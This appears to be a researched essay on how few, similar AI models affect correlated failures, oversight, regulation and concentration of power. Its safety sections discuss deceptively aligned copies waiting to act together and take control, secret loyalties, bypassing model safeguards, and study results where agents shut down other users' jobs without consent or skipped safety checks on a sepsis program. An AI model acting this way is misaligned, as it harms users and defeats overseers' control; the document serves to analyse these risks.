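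Training repeatedly on the same data can also work, provided the errors come mainly from random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. Let ρ be an upper limit on how often a change of dataset changes the model's answer about a person when those random choices stay the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that all k models fail is at most

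(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 5 percent and ρ is 1 percent, then for at least nine datasets in ten, three models trained on the same dataset would all fail together at most 0.8 percent of the time. With a separate, independent dataset for each model, all three would fail together about 0.01 percent of the time.

Retraining doesn't help if the data leave out a group of people. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a small group of qualified but unusual applicants. A random dataset of 10,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and then every model trained on it may reject them all. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires a dataset of about 46,000 people, no matter how many models the developer trains.

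A shared base model can cause the same problem. Suppose that, on some kind of case, models built on nine out of ten bases are wrong 1 percent of the time, and models built on the tenth are wrong 50 percent of the time. If three companies independently fine-tune the same randomly chosen base, all three will be wrong together about 1.25 percent of the time, almost entirely because they might all be using the bad base. If each company instead picks its own base at random, this falls to about 0.02 percent.

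Cohen and colleagues suggest that when joint failure would be very harmful, training two weaker models on separate halves of the data may be better than using one stronger model twice. Their theorems concern yes-or-no classifiers, and nobody can collect a second, independent dataset on the scale of the internet for a language model. Splitting a frontier model's data in half would also make both resulting models less capable overall. The approach looks more practical for fraud detection or loan decisions, where the models are small and cheap to train.

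### Whether varied teams have better ideas

In research, a team can fail nine times and still succeed if the tenth attempt works. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries will therefore come from varied teams of AI systems rather than a single brilliant one. They expect such teams to search more widely, pursue unpopular hypotheses for longer, and let some members take risks while others check the results. One of their examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers blamed acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right.

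If ten researchers each have an independent 10 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it stays at 10 percent. But a single researcher with a 70 percent chance would beat the varied team, so the argument for variety depends on how much better the best model is. Singer and Garzino Demo rely mainly on the history of science and on mathematical models of groups, which show how variety can help but not how often it helps real AI teams.

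Experiments with AI teams have given mixed results, according to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). One reason may be that a team has to recognise its best idea. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that mixing models helps only if the selector chooses well enough among their answers. Suppose copies of one strong model produce answers that score 60 points, while a mixed team's answers average 55 but the best scores 75. Choosing at random from the mixed team gives 55 on average, so a selector has to close more than a quarter of the gap between 55 and 75 to beat the copies. In the paper's 42 tasks, having a judge pick one answer always worked better than blending the answers. Varied teams should therefore do best on problems such as proofs and programs, where a computer can check which answer is right.

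A team's members may not need different weights. The cheapest way to vary a team is to run one model several times and rely on chance to make the answers differ. A developer can also give each instance a different role, such as economist or political theorist. Singer and Garzino Demo think roles can provide some of the benefits of variety, but they warn that a model asked to criticise its own work will usually miss what it missed while doing the work.

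Assigning different roles has, by itself, helped little in experiments. In *MARS* (2025), copies of a model reviewed answers. Telling some to be conservative and others aggressive brought almost no gain over ordinary randomness, and the aggressive reviewers sometimes talked the team out of correct answers. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that groups with more varied personas did no better than groups with similar ones. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) found that disagreeable personalities had little effect on coding but made open-ended research collaboration substantially worse.

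These experiments varied how the instances responded more than what they knew. Contexts can also contain different evidence, such as one laboratory's unpublished failures, and an instance given that evidence may find something that other copies of the same model can't. So different contexts are probably enough for dividing up a search or bringing in new facts, but they are less likely to correct a mistake that the model learned in training. Different weights help more with such mistakes, although the error correlations in the previous section suggest that even models from different companies will often miss the same thing.

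### What happened in coding contests

People who work with AI may supply some of the missing variety. Burtch examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors build machine-learning models for the same task. Many such programs contain a seed, an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long used 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92 percent by May 2026.

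Burtch measured similarity in two ways to see whether the programs had also become more alike in substance. One compared the text of the code. The other used a model that places programs close together if they take a similar approach, even with different variable names. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar the approaches were. Most of the convergence was in routine matters such as variable names, loading data and drawing graphs. The choice of machine-learning algorithm stayed as varied as before.

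The margin of error for approach is wide enough to include a decline as fast as the one in the text. Contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches, though the effect was about half as large as it was for the text.

According to Burtch, only the details converged because competitors told the AI which method to use and left the details to it. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals haven't tried. Both conditions could disappear as AI agents do more of the work. A company that tells a thousand copies of one model only what result it wants is leaving the choice of method to the model too.

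## What few models mean for oversight

A company that lets copies of one model do its work, and even choose its methods, needs to know whether it can trust that model. Having few models makes this easier in one way, because test results for a model apply to every copy with the same weights. A correction to those weights can also reach every copy, but any flaw the testers miss will be in every copy too.

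### Flaws together or apart

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems do important work, and that each model has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw that its developer's tests missed. On average, 50 of the 1,000 systems are flawed, however many models they run on. If they all run on one model, there is a 5 percent chance that every system is flawed. If they are split equally among ten models whose flaws are independent, the chance that every system is flawed falls to 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, but the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 40 percent.

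Real models share data and methods, so their flaws probably aren't independent. The last column below shows the results if half of each model's 5 percent risk comes from a cause that affects all ten models at once.

| | One model | Ten models, independent flaws | Ten models, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed systems | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that some systems are flawed | 5% | 40% | 25% |
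| Chance that all systems are flawed | 5% | almost zero | 2.5% |

Adding an eleventh model, or a hundredth, wouldn't bring the 2.5 percent down.

Whether one model or ten is safer depends on how flaws cause harm. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives an example with two beliefs that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If either wrong belief is enough to cause a loss, losses occur 36 percent of the time when the errors are independent and 20 percent when they are fully shared. If both beliefs must be wrong, the figures are 4 percent and 20 percent. By the same reasoning, one model is safer than ten if a single flawed AI system could do irreversible damage, but ten are much safer if sound systems can detect and contain a flawed one. People who disagree about how many models the world should have may be disagreeing about how well good AI systems could stop bad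 ones.

With few models, evaluators can also test each one more thoroughly. Suppose each model starts with a 20 percent chance of a flaw, and a month of testing finds half of the remaining flaws. Evaluators with ten months could test each of ten models for a month, which would leave each with a 10 percent chance of a flaw. If they tested one model for all ten months, they would reduce its chance to 0.02 percent. However, if existing tests cannot find half of all flaws, the chance is 15 percent after one month and 10 percent after ten, so the extra testing achieves much less.

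The owner of a widely used model can correct every copy at once with an update, but may need to take the model offline while working out what went wrong. If no other model can do the work, shutting it down would be very disruptive, so the owner has a strong reason to leave it running.

### Aligned together or misaligned together

A defender of the argument from compute costs drew four conclusions from it about AI safety. One is that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist at the same time. If the systems share weights, or at least a training method, then nearly all of them or nearly none of them are trying to do what people want. People with aligned AI would therefore seldom have to compete against a group of misaligned AIs.

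Safety researchers had been asking whether people could win such a contest by copying any strategy that a misaligned AI might use to gain influence. The idea that they could is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The critic from the earlier debate didn't see how similarity among AI systems affected this question, unless it meant that no such contest would happen and the question didn't matter. The defender replied that the assumption can also fail within a single system. An AI might be much better at pursuing simple, measurable goals than at pursuing what people value, which would be a problem even without a misaligned rival.

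How likely aligned and misaligned systems are to coexist depends on whether similar training produces similar values, which the evidence doesn't settle. Narrow fine-tuning has changed how some copies of the same base model behave on unrelated subjects, so even a world with one base model could contain both.

The defender also concluded that the first advanced system will be decisive, because if later systems inherit its alignment, developers have to get that alignment right before they deploy the system and can't rely on fixing problems afterwards. The critic accepted that this follows if AI systems stay alike over time, but thought people's ability to notice and correct faults was a reason to doubt that they would. The defender answered that many organisations would copy a method even after safety problems had appeared, and that a deceptive system might act before anyone corrected it.

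Each position seems right about a different kind of fault. As with copying between rivals, developers will probably remove the faults that customers notice and pass on those that make a model look better than it is.

### Whether there would be a warning

A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training because good behaviour helps it keep aims that its developers would otherwise remove. The defender is best known for concluding that such systems would probably give no warning. If one got through training, its copies could all wait for a good opportunity and then act at the same time, leaving people no chance to recover.

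To the critic, this looked like a sudden jump from AI systems that could barely deceive anyone to systems that could coordinate almost perfectly. If their abilities grow gradually, people should see clumsy attempts first. An incompetent system might do something obviously bad, a deceptive plan might fail, or a system about to be replaced might try a plan with poor odds. A researcher or another AI might expose the deception. The critic thought that similarity among systems made only the last of these, exposure by another AI, less likely.

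The defender thought it also made a failed or desperate attempt less likely, because copies acting together are harder to stop than one acting alone, and a system has less reason to resist replacement if its successor will have the same goals.

Another participant argued that no sudden jump is necessary. Sailors planning a mutiny can recruit one person at a time and keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them. An AI system could likewise learn to hide its aims and judge its chances before it was strong enough to succeed. The critic agreed that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed, but still expected smaller deceptions before it, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

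Much of this disagreement was about what counts as a warning. The critic thought deception that researchers found in a laboratory could count if it convinced experts. The defender wanted to reserve the term for real harm from a deployed model, and agreed that how alike the systems are hardly affects the chance of finding deception in a laboratory. So if the defender is right about deployment, testing before release matters even more.

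Large numbers of copies could also make a warning more likely. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something that reveals its aims. If there are a million copies and their slips are independent, the chance that at least one slips on a given day is about 63 percent. The defender's conclusion therefore requires copies that are both alike and extremely reliable.

### Same weights, different users

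AI systems will also find it easy to cooperate, because they are built similarly or even share weights. That would make disasters from failed bargaining between AIs less likely, though it would help misaligned copies act together.

The critic thought this argument proved too much, because humans are built alike and still fail to reach bargains. Even exact copies may compete for the last ticket if they serve different users. Such goals are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them, so identical weights don't guarantee identical interests. The defender accepted this, at least for AI systems that serve users with such goals, but expected the most dangerous bargaining to be between aligned and misaligned systems, and thought the two would not exist together.

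*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents cooperate when they serve different people. In each of 77 scenarios, several users made competing requests for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs, one agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and these agents all ran on the same model and could communicate.

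The separate agents generally did worse. When researchers had to share a computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64 percent. In the clinic, when patients gave their information over several calls, the separate agents succeeded with 70 percent of urgent patients and the single agent with 85 percent.

Some of this was conflict. In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But much of it was inaction or poor communication. As budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase was nearly always sent one user's key request, but had it in context only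 about half to two-thirds of the time when it paid.

Simple changes often helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and bookings with Opus 5, 46 percent succeeded without any change, and 73 percent succeeded when software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Adding a team lead improved the results with the shared budget.

Sharing weights is therefore not enough for good cooperation when each copy has its own user and sees only part of the situation. These results are weaker evidence against the fear that misaligned copies would act together, because those copies would share an aim and these agents did not. Each team also consisted of copies of a single model, so the results don't show whether copies cooperate better than different models would.

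### Teams with nobody in charge of safety

Copies with a common goal can still behave worse together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

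With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

This weakens the claim that one evaluation covers every copy. An evaluator who tested Mythos Preview alone could not have predicted how a team of its copies would behave on the sepsis task, and testing the team on the news task would also have been misleading. The weights were the same, but the results also depended on how the developer arranged the copies.

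Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, it fell to about four points, too small to distinguish from chance. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

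Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it.

Nobody tested these teams with reviewers that ran on another company's models. A different model might notice something that Claude misses, but switching models may not help much if reviewers ignore faults outside their assigned task. A useful reviewer needs clear responsibility and the authority to act, whichever model it runs on.

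### Different models as checks

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers or to label its training data. This saves human effort, but a model prone to the same mistakes as the one it checks may approve them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how alike two models are in a way that doesn't reward them for both being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

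On a multiple-choice test, observed agreement is the average chance that both models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If the two models agree 75 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.28. A score of 0 would mean they agreed no more often than their accuracy implies, and identical, fully confident models would score 1.

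The researchers then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model got 41 percent. So barring a model from judging itself isn't enough to make the judging fair.

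Later tests of whether judges favour their own families have given mixed results. In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge scored agents higher than a GPT judge did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families. A bias that leaves the ranking unchanged may be harmless when a customer is choosing between models, but it could still push an unsafe model over a fixed pass mark.

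Differences between models also seem to help in training. If AI systems become more capable than their supervisors, people may have to train them with labels from weaker models or from humans. The study that introduced the similarity measure imitated this by training larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the small models' own accuracy. The gains were greater on tasks where the two models had been less alike, and this pattern weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy. The study suggests that the larger model gains knowledge that only the smaller one had.

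These results are correlations from small or older models. Nobody has yet tested whether making a model less similar to its supervisor, while keeping its ability the same, improves oversight.

Experiments with newer models suggest that adding a different model helps only a little. Beaumaster and Schrater had models work out which code their teammates used for hints in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. When there was evidence to go on, Claude Opus 5.5 misread a teammate 11 percent of the time. If three copies made errors independently at that rate, they would all be wrong 0.15 percent of the time, but they were all wrong 9 percent of the time. Teams of three different Claude models were all wrong 7.5 percent of the time, even though the models were individually less accurate. Including a GPT model made no further difference, and letting Opus 5.5 reason for 13 times as long didn't make its copies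 more independent.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 57 percent of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 43 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the Claude reviews.

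Agreement among different models is not strong proof of safety. In the study of nine judges described earlier, the judges were right on only 91 percent of the questions where all nine agreed, according to Kohli. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent, and that developers should measure how often models fail together and do so again after every update.

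If there are only a few models, it may be hard to find one that can check another's work. A very different model may be too weak to understand the work, while the capable ones may miss the same errors. This is a reason for governments or large customers to pay for training another model as a checker, even if its output alone wouldn't justify the cost.

### What regulators can inspect

Regulators can inspect each model more thoroughly when there are fewer of them. A regulator with 30 evaluators could spend two person-years on each new model if developers released 15 a year, but less than four person-months on each if they released 100.

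The European Union already has the legal power to carry out this kind of inspection. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among its subjects, so enforcement is starting with two of the leading developers.

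The EU decides which models need extra scrutiny partly by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, and Kumar and Manning expect the number added each year to grow.

A fixed threshold can also miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. As described earlier, Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a threshold at that level would miss them. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP about 15 months later using only 10²⁵. Regulators could then inspect many mediocre models above the threshold and miss a better one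 below it.

Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That number is manageable, but the rule still measures compute, so a very efficient developer could fall below the threshold. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. And because the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model, a model that could help someone build a weapon could drop out of the rule without becoming any safer.

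Regulators could use compute to decide which models to look at first, then test those models' abilities to decide which need a full inspection. Checking each base model once would keep the list short, but the sepsis experiment suggests that regulators should also test teams of copies, and a customer's fine-tuning can introduce faults that the base model didn't have.

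## Who holds power when few models do most of the work

Regulators can inspect a model without having any say in what it is for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, fears that very few people will have that say. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he predicted that one to five companies would each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs. He described these as "basically 10 minds" that would get to decide almost everything.

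The argument has four steps. Large training runs and data centres have such large returns to scale that only a few companies stay at the top. Those companies run many copies of a few models instead of many different ones. Copies of one model share its values, so they count as one mind. If those minds are superintelligent (far more capable than any person), their values determine what armies of robots do and what people read on their phones.

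The evidence in earlier sections supports the first two steps for the most advanced models, although the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026. A customer may hardly notice a three-month lag, but it could be decisive if the leading developers' AI had taken over AI research and was improving fast. The last step is about systems that don't exist yet, and it assumes people either hand decisions over to them or can't stop them from taking control.

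### When copies count as one decision-maker

Copies that follow different users' instructions can compete for the same last ticket, so they are not one decision-maker in any ordinary sense. But users leave many details unspecified, and those choices then depend on the model's own habits. Suppose a million people ask their agents to buy printer paper and don't care which of two equally good brands they get. If all the agents run on one model that picks brand A 51 percent of the time, that shifts 10,000 purchases from B to A compared with an even split. The maker of brand B would notice this bias in total sales, even though it would be invisible in any single purchase. If the agents run on ten models, each leaning one percentage point towards A or B at random, most of the bias cancels and the net shift is typically about 3,200 purchases. With 10,000 models, it would be about 100.

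Developers can also overrule users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks requests that look dangerous. It stops one trick for bypassing the Fable 5 model's safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, a trade-off Anthropic made for every user of the model.

Whether a million copies of a model count as one decision-maker depends on the decision. They act more like a million when users give clear instructions, and more like one when users leave the choice open or the developer forbids something. A worse possibility is that a model follows its users' instructions faithfully for years but has a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to side with whoever planted it when the stakes are high enough. It would then be hard to tell from the model's everyday behaviour how many decision-makers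 there were.

### Who sets the values

Kokotajlo said in 2025 that nobody sets AI models' values, because nobody had solved the alignment problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still thought no company had solved it well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Developers do have some control over models' everyday behaviour, because they choose what to reward in training. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that the character of AI models is one of the most important and most neglected influences on how the arrival of superintelligence goes. He would give models mildly prosocial drives instead of a particular moral view. Developers can already do something like this, but they can't yet guarantee that the character will hold in situations unlike those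 in training.

If developers learn to specify an AI's values exactly, Kokotajlo expects a company's chief executive to choose those values, which would leave between one and a hundred people deciding for everyone. He would prefer a democratic process in which everyone votes on which values the few AIs must have. He thinks this would be easier to achieve than a world in which AI develops gradually on millions of small, separately owned clusters of chips.

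A vote would spread power over the models' values, but only while the people who run the models respect the result. Someone who has the weights could train different values into the models, and someone who controls the data centres could refuse to run the approved version.

### Weights, hardware and access

Whoever controls a model's weights can change how it behaves, whoever controls the hardware decides how many copies run, and whoever controls access decides which customers may use them. One company can control all three, but control is often split between organisations.

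Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few organisations own enough hardware to run many copies of it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that some of these models run on a laptop or even a phone. A workforce of copies, however, needs a data centre. At 50 sessions per chip, the figure used earlier for a model with 70 billion parameters, a million sessions take 20,000 H100s. Renting those at $3 an hour each costs about $530 million a year. Nearly all organisations running a model at that scale would have to use chips belonging to a few large cloud companies.

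Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute doesn't think the industry settled on such large models by accident. Companies with cloud businesses have dominated AI development for a decade, and they can afford large models more easily than smaller competitors can.

Anthropic's Claude is nearly the reverse. Only Anthropic can change the weights, but customers can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing power and is one of its main investors.

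Someone who has neither a model's weights nor the hardware it runs on can still control access to it. In June 2026, the US government ended worldwide use of two Claude models by sending one letter.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix software weaknesses. On Friday evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States.

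The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order didn't target. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. It later reported that several weaker models could find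 the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the one attack program in the report. If that is right, the order removed very little danger, because the other models stayed on sale.

Most users had substitutes. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working. The Next Web describes developers going back to those models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was a significant step down for coding.

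Open-weight models were a third choice. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, puts DeepSeek V4 at about the level of American models from February and March. DeepSeek V4 cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 around the same time and advertised it as intelligence that nobody could withdraw.

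Users of Mythos 5 were worse off, since Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On June 26, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for approved American organisations, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and later on the three big clouds. Anthropic was then still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

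This was a mild test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. A hospital or bank that had relied on one model for two years would have had to test a replacement, rewrite its instructions and retrain any adapters, perhaps within hours.

For customers abroad, switching to another American company also gave less protection than it seemed to, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have to obey the same government. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon quotes, expected companies and governments to start looking at models from outside the United States. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

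Open weights offer better protection against this threat. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments can't in practice contain a model once its developer has published the weights. A foreign bank that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But the bank still needs chips to run it, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

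### Four possible markets

Being cut off from a model does little harm if another model will do the same work. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), an analysis written for European policymakers, bases its scenarios on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where power settles |
|---|---|---|---|
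| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Makers of applications, and firms that control distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | General-purpose ones largely are, specialised ones aren't | Little | Firms with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | A few frontier developers |

Cloud and chip companies do well in all four cases. Even if AI models were cheap and interchangeable, European businesses would run them in American companies' data centres, on hardware made elsewhere.

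Big AI is the only scenario that looks much like Kokotajlo's world. According to Gahntz, it is also the only one that would justify the enormous valuations of the leading AI companies. Brent Crude AI has just as few developers, but they would have much less power. Their tokens would be as interchangeable as barrels of oil, so no developer could charge much more than the others or threaten a customer very effectively.

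The market in 2026 has features of more than one scenario. Schneier on Security calls the models "basically commodities" because the best ones perform and behave similarly. But Anthropic could still charge twice Moonshot's price, and nothing quite replaced Mythos 5.

Gahntz asks who profits and who can dictate terms, but the answer doesn't settle who shapes the models' judgement. If models are interchangeable because they are nearly the same, switching protects a customer from a greedy supplier but not from a bias that all the models share.

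### One Western project or several

Some people want to concentrate AI development more than the market would, by merging the West's leading AI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether that would be wise. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. It would also lose some benefits of rivalry, since competitors look for faults in each other's systems and try to appear more responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's compute might give the United States a big enough lead to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might pool its own, and a project set up to beat China might find it politically hard to stop.

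The effect on security is just as uncertain. If five projects each have a 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. A single well-guarded project should have a lower risk, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world, so foreign spies would try harder and sooner. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects if it wanted to.

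The strongest arguments against merging AI projects into one concern power. A single project would face no competitor with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to others. It would probably be closer to the government, and its staff could more easily build a secret loyalty into its models without outsiders finding out. The project's designers could limit these dangers, for example by restricting it to pretraining and safety tests and requiring it to share its models with companies that fine-tune them and sell access. But a powerful project might later ignore such rules, whereas separate companies have to offer good services to survive, whatever the rules are.

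Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure and thinks the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also leans against merging. It grants that many independent developers could spread dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, but warns that a single organisation would be a single point of failure and would test its systems less thoroughly than a whole industry does.

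Forethought also argues that economies of scale don't make a single project inevitable. If revenue is more than twice the cost of training, two projects can each cover their costs. Governments could also limit a leading project's advantage by requiring it to sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows 28-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a buyer would be at most about eight months behind.

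The June order complicates this comparison because it showed that a government can exert a lot of control over separate companies without merging them. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Several projects under such a system are less independent of one another than several companies usually are.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

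By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading companies wanted to go more slowly. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories of a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to do so. The usual reason for involving governments was that no company could risk slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-part plan for slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

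Critics suspected that the plan would benefit the companies proposing it. Allyn (2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*) reports the worry that a slowdown would consolidate these companies' power just as others were catching up. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and objects to letting the industry police itself. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

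Whether they are right depends on what the rule restricts. Suppose followers are three months behind:

- If only the leaders slow to half speed, the followers catch up in about six months.
- If everyone slows to half speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but followers need six months instead of three to reach the leaders' present level. The leaders can sell unrivalled models for twice as long.
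- If nobody may go beyond a fixed level of ability, the leaders stop there and the followers soon join them.
- If developers need a licence that only established companies can get, newcomers may never arrive.

A slowdown can therefore weaken the leaders or protect them, depending more on who is allowed to take part than on the pace. The economist Luis Garicano made a similar point about open-weight models, according to The Executive Brief. If frontier companies frighten governments into banning these models, the natural next step is to permit only "trusted developers". Customers would then lose open-weight models, the substitute that was hardest to take away from them in June.

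The safety case for slowing down could still be sound even if its advocates would profit from a slowdown. Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by writing the rules themselves and applying the tightest limits to whoever is ahead. Doing nothing wouldn't guarantee an open market either. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if the AI boom ends in a crash, as railway booms did, the dominant firms could absorb their weaker rivals unless regulators act first.
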